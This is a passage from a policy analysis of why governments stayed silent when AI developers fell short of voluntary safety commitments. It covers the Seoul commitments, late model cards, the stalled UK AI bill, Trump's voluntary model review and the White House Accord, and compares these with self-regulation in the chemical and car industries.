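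Ministers did not say that growth came before safety, so this explanation has to be inferred from their aims. When Kyle announced AISI's change of name in February 2025, he said it would help "unleash AI and grow the economy", but he also called keeping citizens safe the main job of any government (Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*). AI companies can choose where to put their laboratories and data centres, and a government that rebukes them may seem less welcoming. Google announced a £5 billion British investment shortly before Trump's state visit in September 2025. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* says a technology deal with the United States helped secure more than £24 billion of private investment in November 2025 alone. A minister might well have thought a late model card too minor to raise with companies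 investing on that scale.

### The race with China

Trump has made the American version of the argument more bluntly. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether it should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). He said some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to a later Associated Press report carried by the broadcaster WFTV.

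Trump's policy had been the same since he took office. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, his administration published a plan in mid-2025 to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny, and in June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. David Sacks, until recently his chief adviser on AI, told developers in September that they could slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks expected the fear of product-liability lawsuits to keep companies careful. On that view, safety promises are a company's own business, and officials have no reason to enforce them.

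The worry about China has some basis, since Beijing has rejected any slowdown and Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with the best American models. That is a reason not to delay models, but keeping most of the broken promises would not have delayed any. Google and OpenAI both said they had tested their models before release and were late only with the reports. Publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card on time might have taken a few employees away from other work for a week or two, which would not have given China the lead.

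### The AI bill that never came

The best evidence that growth mattered to British ministers is that they promised an AI law and did not introduce it. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). By the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative programme, the new government was already more cautious, committing only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers.

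The government was supposed to have a draft ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece by a critic who sponsored a rival bill on AI regulation. In a written answer of 15 January 2025, published by the UK Parliament, a minister still promised "new, binding requirements" and a permanent footing for AISI. The minister also described safety and trust as important for capturing the opportunities of AI, so at that point the government was presenting regulation as a help to growth.

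The government originally planned a short bill on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. TechMarketView (2025), a British technology analyst firm, reports that the bill would have required companies to submit these models to AISI for testing. That would have turned the promise Sunak announced at Bletchley into law. In June 2025, however, Kyle said he would introduce a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, which could delay legislation until May 2026.

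Kyle left the technology ministry that September. His department had not even published a consultation by then, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Ministers then indicated that one would come in late autumn, but it had not appeared by the following spring.

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, although ministers had promised rules for AI developers less than two years earlier. It included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, would let businesses try out new products, including AI, under controlled conditions where existing rules slow them down. The bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth. *The King's Speech* (2026), an analysis by the technology industry's trade body, techUK, noted that Starmer had made growth the "primary engine" of the whole programme.

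Andy Burnham's government had not introduced the promised bill by the autumn of 2026 either, although Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports frustration in the House of Lords at the delay. On 30 November, Burnham warned MPs about the dangers of AI and, according to 10 Downing Street, announced a new cabinet committee on AI, but he did not announce a law for frontier developers.

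From early 2025, the delay also made it awkward for ministers to criticise companies for missing a self-imposed deadline, because ministers were also missing a deadline they had set themselves.

### Stated reasons and suspected ones

Ministers and officials have given several reasons on the record for having no bill, but they have not cited investment or relations with Washington. Kyle's reason in June 2025 was that he wanted a broader law. In December 2025 his former department insisted that AI was already regulated and that the existing framework could keep pace with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

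At Labour's 2026 party conference, Kanishka Narayan gave a stranger reason for not legislating. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the power supplies and data centres to build such a system and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said the minister was overstating the law, because developers who train a model on unlicensed material risk a civil lawsuit from the owners but are not forbidden to train. Narayan's argument also does not address the bill Labour had promised, which was for the handful of companies with the most powerful models. Nearly all of those companies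 train their models abroad and sell them in Britain.

The economic and diplomatic reasons come from reporters, critics and unnamed insiders. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* relays a claim by anonymous Labour sources in February 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. TechMarketView gives the same motive for the longer delay in June, and adds that ministers feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies and scrutiny of American firms could harm relations with their government. The two accounts may rest on the same newspaper's reporting, so they should not count as independent confirmation. A LabourList contributor, a party member who wanted the bill, gave only the vague explanation of "competing priorities".

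The unnamed sources' account is still believable. Trump had complained in January 2025 that European fines on American technology companies were "a form of taxation". At the Paris summit in February, his vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Even without a secret warning, British ministers could have guessed how Washington would react to a law aimed mainly at American companies.

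Voters do not seem to have been the obstacle, since nearly four in five Britons wanted an AI regulator in a YouGov poll cited by City AM. That makes it more likely that ministers were thinking of companies, or of Washington, when they let the bill stall. But even the anonymous accounts are about the bill, and none describes an official deciding to keep quiet about a particular company's unmet promise.

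### Three agreements that left out Seoul

While the bill was stuck, the government signed cooperation agreements with three of the developers that had made the Seoul commitments. All three agreements are memorandums of understanding, which set out intentions but are not binding.

Kyle and Amodei signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025, within days of the deadline for safety frameworks. The memorandum covers AI tools to help citizens find government information and services, support for start-ups and scientific research, the security of the supply chain for advanced AI, and continued joint research with AISI on AI risks. The government later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, and Anthropic says this work builds on the memorandum.

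The UK government's agreement with OpenAI followed on 21 July 2025. Two weeks earlier, the government had offered only a general statement about Google's promises, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a safety report. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with the aim of speeding up "AI-driven economic growth". OpenAI and the ministry would look for ways to use its models in government and business, and might explore a role for the company in AI Growth Zones, areas ministers have chosen for data centres. On safety, it allows for a new programme to share technical information with AISI.

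Google DeepMind's agreement is the most detailed. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December and due to last 36 months, the company would explore a version of Gemini for government departments, seek to develop another based on England's national curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its research tools. It would also give the AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access" to its frontier models. Of the terms in the three agreements, this comes closest to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it leaves the central question open because priority access need not mean access before release. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a companion agreement on research, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning.

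None of the three memorandums mentions the Seoul commitments or asks the company to publish a safety framework or timely model cards. One could read this as growth crowding out safety, since economic plans take up most of each text.

But the companies could easily have accepted a sentence reaffirming the Seoul commitments, since the agreements were not legally binding and all three companies had published frameworks. Ministers who were afraid of frightening off investors could safely have included one. The omission looks more like a sign that the drafters were not thinking about the Seoul commitments at all, although Feryal Clark was still citing them to MPs that July.

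### What a rebuke would have cost

A government can put growth first and still say that a report is late. Decisions to build data centres and laboratories depend on electricity, planning permission, skilled staff and customers, and it is hard to believe that Google would have moved billions of pounds because a junior minister wrote in July 2025 that its model card should have come out in March. Google announced its £5 billion investment within weeks of parliamentarians accusing it of breaking its word. Those critics were not ministers, so the example proves little about how Google would have reacted to official criticism, but it does not support the fear that criticism drives investment away.

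British ministers were also ready to confront AI companies over other issues. They asked Parliament for powers over chatbots and said they would enforce the law on the illegal images that Grok produced, although Grok's owner, Elon Musk, was among the Americans they had most reason not to offend. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act because she was worried about teenagers and chatbots. Ministers had the same concern for growth in all these cases but acted anyway, apparently because voters could see the harm.

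The American record fits the simple form of this explanation even less well. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable rested on export-control law and lasted a couple of weeks. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. A withdrawal hurts a leading American developer far more than a critical press release would. Keeping dangerous tools from foreign rivals can fairly be called part of beating China, but the order still shows that the government was willing to hurt an American company when it thought the danger was serious. A simpler explanation for its silence in 2025 is that nobody in the White House thought a missing model card was serious.

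Rivalry with China should also have given governments a reason to criticise some shortfalls. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, was missing from METR's list of published frameworks. Pointing this out would have suited an American administration that wanted to show that American developers were the trustworthy ones, and would have put no American investment in Britain at risk. Neither the American nor the British government is known to have done so.

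The explanation also doesn't account for earlier cases. The Biden White House criticised no company over its 2023 promises, yet it imposed a reporting duty on the largest developers, so it was not just trying to avoid burdening them. In spring 2024, months before Hassabis spoke to Starmer's cabinet, British ministers were already declining to name the companies that had withheld models from AISI.

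No known document shows a British or American official deciding, for economic reasons, not to criticise a company. This absence is weaker evidence against the explanation than it sounds, since officials rarely write a memo when they decide to say nothing, and any papers that do exist may not have been obtained yet. But without such a document, the claim that governments stayed silent to protect growth remains an inference from what ministers wanted.

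## Explanation four: the governments that took the promises left office

Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley testing arrangement in November 2023 and lost office eight months later. President Biden left office eighteen months after the first companies made their promises at the White House. According to this explanation, the politicians with a reason to defend the promises had left office by the time companies broke them, and their successors had little interest in enforcing agreements they had not made.

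### Who was in office when companies fell short

| When | Shortfall | Leaders who obtained the promise | Leaders in office at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Three of four leading developers had reportedly not given AISI a model before release | Sunak | Sunak |
| May to August 2024 | OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card three months after the model | Biden | Biden |
| February 2025 | Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories missed the deadline for a safety framework | Sunak and Yoon | Starmer, and an acting president in South Korea |
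| March to June 2025 | Google published its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages after release | Biden, Sunak and Yoon | Trump and Starmer |
| September 2026 | Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 | Sunak | Burnham |

In Britain, Keir Starmer's Labour Party defeated Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. Sunak had called the election the day after he and the South Korean government announced the Seoul commitments, so his ministers had almost no time to follow them up. Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by September 2026, but he is also Labour, so he did not inherit the promises from a rival party.

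In December 2024, South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had co-hosted the Seoul summit. An acting president was running the country when the framework deadline passed, and Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party, took office in June 2025. During this political crisis, the government was unlikely to press Samsung for a policy document.

### Why a successor might ignore the promises

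A new minister gains little by enforcing a predecessor's agreement. Sunak can claim the credit if Google publishes its reports on time, but the new minister looks weak if Google refuses a public demand to do so. The political advisers who negotiated the promises have usually left with their boss, and the new team may not know what the companies said during the negotiations. Not knowing would matter most for an agreement like Bletchley, because Sunak claimed more in his speech than the written statement recorded.

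But successors also have a reason to expose broken promises, which make the previous government look naive. Labour could have pointed out in 2024 that Sunak's "landmark agreement" had left AISI waiting for models. Trump, who often criticises Biden, could have cited the companies' 53% average as proof that Biden's deal was worthless. Neither is known to have done so. Perhaps the new governments cared too little about the promises even to attack them, which would fit the explanation, but they had more to gain from speaking up than the explanation suggests.

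### What the new governments dropped

The White House commitments did not formally lapse when Biden left office, because no regulation had replaced them. In its July 2023 fact sheet, archived by AGORA, the White House had presented them alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. But Trump revoked the order, including its reporting duty, and Congress had not passed the legislation.

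Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. His July 2025 AI plan aimed to cut "red tape and onerous regulation", according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. A company lawyer reading those documents could reasonably have concluded that the federal government would not check whether companies had kept their 2023 commitments.

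Both governments also dropped "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The British change also affected the institute's scope. Computer Weekly reported that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team on criminal misuse. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

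Both institutes kept testing unreleased models after they were renamed, so the new names matter less than they seem to. The American institute also widened its access. According to the accounting firm EY, the Trump administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to let it see models before release. In 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had such agreements.

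The other symbolic break came at the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Their refusal did not cancel the Seoul commitments, a separate agreement to which Britain had added four companies only days before. But the summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks, and Britain, which had hosted the commitments the previous year, spent it in a dispute over the declaration.

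The summits moved away from safety. The 2023 Bletchley declaration focused heavily on it, but the later New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", a position close to the Trump administration's, according to the American technology news site MeriTalk.

### The governments that stayed long enough to act

Sunak's ministers obtained the promises but were no tougher than their successors, which suggests that changes of government were not the main reason for the silence. In spring 2024 they declined to name the developers that had not given AISI their models, even after a committee of MPs asked them to.

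Biden had eighteen months with his own promises, and his officials are not known to have criticised any company by name in that time.

This comparison is a little unfair to Biden and Sunak, because neither faced a breach as plain as a missing framework. The promises they could have enforced had no dates, and the first firm deadline fell three weeks after Biden left office and seven months after Sunak did. They might have reacted to a company that missed it. But Sunak's government would not answer the simple question of whether a developer had handed over a model.

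New governments were in office when companies failed to deliver the promised frameworks, as the explanation predicts. But Britain's Labour ministers had treated the Seoul commitments as their own. They recruited new signatories, said they would build a law on the promises, and told MPs in July 2025 that they expected every company to stand by them. They would not have done this if they had abandoned a rival's agreement. The explanation fits Washington better, where the Trump White House is not known to have mentioned the 2023 promises.

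Trump has since obtained voluntary promises himself, which allows a further test of this explanation. If the problem was that the earlier promises were inherited, we would expect officials to put more effort into these.

### Trump's voluntary review of new models

On 2 June 2026, seventeen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), government agencies were to build classified tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers could ask about a model still under development.

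Under the order, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the two sides would choose together. Since 30 days was a maximum, offering a single day would still count as taking part. The order set no penalty for staying out, and Trump added a clause saying it must not be read as creating mandatory licences or clearance for new models.

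The industry had helped to keep the order mild. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for a nearly identical draft in late May, but cancelled the event after overnight lobbying by prominent figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Earlier drafts reportedly had a 90-day review period (Gungor, 2026, *Trump issues executive order for 30-day voluntary review of advanced AI*). Trump later signed the order without a public ceremony (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

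Officials then had 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 4 August they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The administration finalised the framework that month but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered to Britain that autumn, when AISI lost its access.

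Secrecy makes it impossible for outsiders to tell when a company has fallen short. If a company agreed to give the government four weeks with a model and gave it four days, only the company and the officials would know. There may be good reasons to keep the tests themselves classified. But De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that American export controls have for decades combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment.

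De Mooy also argues that the review was less voluntary than it looked. In the eight weeks after the order, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before making it widely available. She thinks the companies probably decided that resisting the government would be worse for them than complying. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

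So the Trump administration could put heavy pressure on a developer when it wanted to, but there is no known case of it doing so over a broken voluntary commitment.

### The text of the White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were at the same lunch, but their companies, which had both made the 2023 promises, did not sign.

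The text takes up one page and describes four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What each company should do | What the Accord does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking | How bad a result has to be before the company must act |
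| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How quickly it must fix them |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, and what counts as independent |
| Board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | What happens if it does not |

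The lawyer who used to negotiate security agreements for the American government criticized the Accord's wording in Homeland Security Newswire. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has breached a statement of belief. The former negotiator found "will" only in the undertaking to meet regularly to set standards.

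The Accord does contain a promise, but it has no date and no measure of success. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an article in the conservative Western Journal that quotes most of the text, includes a later sentence in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

The government also did not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm to check controls that the firm had helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her point about the accord's text is correct.

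The bigger weakness for outsiders is that none of the four layers includes publication. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board, so a company could ignore the findings without outsiders ever learning that there were any. Under both the 2023 promises and the Seoul commitments, companies had to publish something, which is how researchers and journalists found most of the shortfalls.

### "Morally binding"

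Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reports that it is not legally enforceable. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and said that regulation came automatically from the Justice Department and the FBI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The June order told the attorney general to prioritize AI-assisted hacking, and those agencies might pursue a developer whose agents broke into a hospital's computers. But they investigate crimes, so they have no obvious reason to act against a company that hires its auditor late.

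Musk said the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading its own. The four layers give that job to outside auditors, so his description fits at most the meetings on standards. Three years earlier, Sunak had used the same image to argue that governments should do the marking.

Zuckerberg said the aim was to assure customers that the technology "works in the way that we intend". This could matter later because the FTC can more easily treat a promise to customers as a commercial claim than a promise to a president.

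The companies and Trump put off legislation. The Accord says only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

### What happened after the signing

Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to an updated version of Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's news story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by four officials, including the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. The American law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes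 the force's job as coordinating federal policy and writing a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. It does not list checking the companies' audits among the force's tasks.

The law firm also sees a legal risk in the companies' plan to meet and set standards together. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to slow AI down, so the companies' lawyers may want their clients to agree on as little as possible at those meetings.

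The administration did follow up. On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, members of its AI task force met all six signatories and set dates for several of the promises, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
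- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

Reuters does not mention any company that had already hired its auditor. Many developers had internal safety teams before the Accord, so this part may need little new work.

This is more than the Biden White House is known to have publicly asked of any company over the promises it had obtained. It gives the explanation some support, since Trump's officials put more effort into an agreement he had signed than into the one they inherited. But Biden's officials set no dates for their own agreement, so obtaining a promise does not by itself make a government follow it up. The break-ins by AI agents that summer and voters' growing hostility to AI before the midterm elections probably gave Trump's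 officials a stronger reason to be seen doing something.

The White House announced no penalty for missing the dates, and each company's own board will judge its compliance. However, if one of the six has no auditor in January, the administration that obtained the promise will still be in office and able to cite a missed deadline, a situation neither Biden nor Sunak ever faced.

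## Explanation five: voluntary promises were never meant to be punished

None of the governments attached a penalty to the promises it obtained, and according to this explanation, they left penalties out on purpose. A government that punishes companies for missing a voluntary promise has changed the terms, and companies will be warier the next time it asks for one. On this view, officials who kept quiet about a late report were honoring the original terms.

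No official seems to have defended the silence in those words, but some government statements fit this explanation. The Biden White House promised only to remind companies of their responsibilities. The British technology ministry told Computer Weekly that the Seoul commitments were "a historic first", as if the signing were the achievement.

### The case for restraint

Companies signed partly because they had little to lose. If British and South Korean officials had warned in advance that they would name or exclude anyone who fell short, company lawyers would have asked for a narrower text or advised against signing. Without such a warning, the two governments got signatures from companies based in six countries, including China, whose government would hardly have let London penalise a Chinese developer. NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development*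 (2024), a British security firm's reaction on the day, noted this geographical spread and called the commitments a significant stride towards global standards.

Punishing signatories also favours companies that never signed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so no minister could accuse it of breaking them, however little it published. If ministers had censured Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 Pro report late, Google would have fared worse than a company that had promised nothing. A public list of defaulters in February 2025 might also have deterred Nvidia or MiniMax, which joined that month.

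The promises were also supposed to lead to law. In 2024 nobody knew exactly what a good safety framework contained, and companies were writing the first ones so that regulators could later copy what worked. Because each company wrote its own framework, penalties at that stage would have discouraged ambitious commitments. A developer that set strict, specific thresholds would have been easier to find in breach than one that promised to take risks seriously.

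These are good arguments against fines, but weaker ones against publicly finding that a company fell short. How much weaker depends on how many companies would sign, and how many would change their behavior, if they knew they could be named, and nobody has those numbers. Suppose sixteen companies sign a promise without penalties and four change what they do because of it. If the prospect of being named had cut the signatories to ten but led six to change, the warning would have been worth giving. If only five had signed and three had changed, it would not have been.

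The argument that voluntary promises were a step toward law has also weakened. It justified patience in 2024, when ministers were promising a bill, but each year without one made a law seem less likely to follow.

### Whether a late model card breaks the Seoul text

A hypothetical case can test the claim that the wording is too loose to prove a breach. Suppose a developer tests its most capable model, releases it on 1 March, and publishes the model card on 22 March. A government lawyer would search AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments for a promise the company had broken.

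| Promise | Qualification | Does a card three weeks late break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's risks before deploying it | None on this point | No, because the company tested the model |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | No date | Not clearly |
| Be open about how it carries out the commitments | No date, and exceptions for added risk and commercial secrets | Not clearly |
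| Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks | No date | Not clearly, though the promise is unmet until the company explains |
| Share with its home government and other trusted bodies what it cannot publish | "As appropriate" | Outsiders cannot tell |

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the commitments. It qualifies risk assessment before and during training, the use of outside test results, the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details. It does not qualify the promise to report publicly on a model. A developer that publishes a model card late therefore cannot use this phrase, the vaguest in the text, as an excuse, but it can point out that the commitments set no deadline for the report.

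The lawyer's best reply is that the signatories promised to follow "current best practices", including public reporting. If good developers publish on the day of release, that timing is arguably part of best practice. But even OpenAI's timing varied, with cards published anywhere from before a release to three months after it. A careful lawyer would not accuse a company of breach on that basis, and Google's denial that it had broken the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro was defensible on the card's timing.

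The definition of frontier AI gives companies another way to avoid the commitments. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, that excludes a developer's second-best model. OpenAI made a similar argument when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

A minister could still have stated the dates on which the model and its card came out, and said that the government would in future read the promise as one to publish a report on the day of release. That would have made it much easier to call the next late card a shortfall. The governments that obtained the promise were well placed to say how they understood it, and the parliamentarians who wrote to Google asked for much the same clarification.

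The clearest shortfall was on the promise to publish a safety framework, which had a deadline and was not qualified by "as appropriate". Loose wording therefore explains ministers' silence about Google much better than their silence about Samsung.

### Responsible Care

Governments' restraint also makes more sense if companies tend to keep promises that nobody enforces. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested this on the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in October 1989. The industry badly needed one after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

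Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes governed companies' practices but set no pollution targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

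King and Lenox measured the effect in four steps:

1. They took the yearly reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.
2. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
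3. They estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release that year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Members tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than other companies in their branch. Membership did not make them improve faster, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members, even though the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

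King and Lenox are cautious about the finding that members did worse, and more confident that the programme had no positive effect. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, members' worse performance was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would have made their releases look higher at the start. The study did not measure accidents or worker safety, where the programme might have helped.

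The result weakens the argument that easy terms are good because they bring in more signatories. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a company can skimp and let the others share the damage. A programme without checks is also most attractive to companies that want to hide poor performance. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", since outsiders can no longer tell good members from bad. Similarly, OpenAI, the highest scorer among the White House signatories, and Apple, the lowest, could both say they had made the same commitments.

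King and Lenox also found that non-members sped up after 1990 while members did not. They suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it. If this reading of the figures is right, a public promise can put pressure on companies that refuse to make it, the opposite of what defenders of restraint fear.

According to King and Lenox, the scholars who expected Responsible Care to work without penalties thought an association could still put pressure on its members by publishing the names of those that fell short, or by embarrassing a lagging chief executive in front of the others. The chemical association considered this pressure its most effective tool, and it held thousands of meetings a year at which companies could apply it. British ministers also gave up this kind of pressure when they declined to say which models AISI could test.

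The industry later tightened the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative said in response to the study that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King claims some of the credit in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing a federal report on the research's influence.

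### When companies follow through

American nuclear power offers a more hopeful example. Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, and judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute the difference partly to the small number of companies and to government regulation that limited competition between them. The industry also had a strong regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute has twice passed its findings on a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know what companies are doing and have no stake in protecting them. They add that journalists and campaign groups can do part of this job by publishing how companies perform.

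*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the facilities had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. The paper concludes that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

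This partly supports the defenders of restraint. Governments may well have been right not to threaten companies into signing in 2023 and 2024, since a company that commits freely seems more likely to mean it. But the facilities that kept their commitments had inspectors visiting them and their rivals. AISI inspects models but isn't responsible for checking whether companies keep their promises, and nobody in Washington had that responsibility either.

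### The European car makers' promise

In 1998 the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, promised to reach the same figure by 2009. According to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), the companies wanted to avoid European legislation. The European Commission formally recognised the promises and reported on progress every year, using car registration data.

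Like the Seoul commitments, the promise was voluntary and made to a public authority that wanted results without passing a law, but it set a numerical target as well as a date, so nobody could dispute the outcome. The figures below, from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010), are in grams per kilometre and adjusted for a change in the test procedure.

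| Association | Target | 2000 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEA (European) | 140 by 2008 | 169.2 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| JAMA (Japanese) | 140 by 2009 | 179.6 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| KAMA (Korean) | 140 by 2009 | 184.2 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

The European makers missed their target by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 grams of theirs, though the Commission notes that the financial crisis changed what people bought in 2009. According to ICCT, a transport research organisation, the target was a 25% cut from 1995, which implies a starting point of about 187 grams. On that basis, the European makers delivered roughly three-quarters of the promised cut. Some of that cut would probably have happened anyway, since fuel-saving technology was improving.

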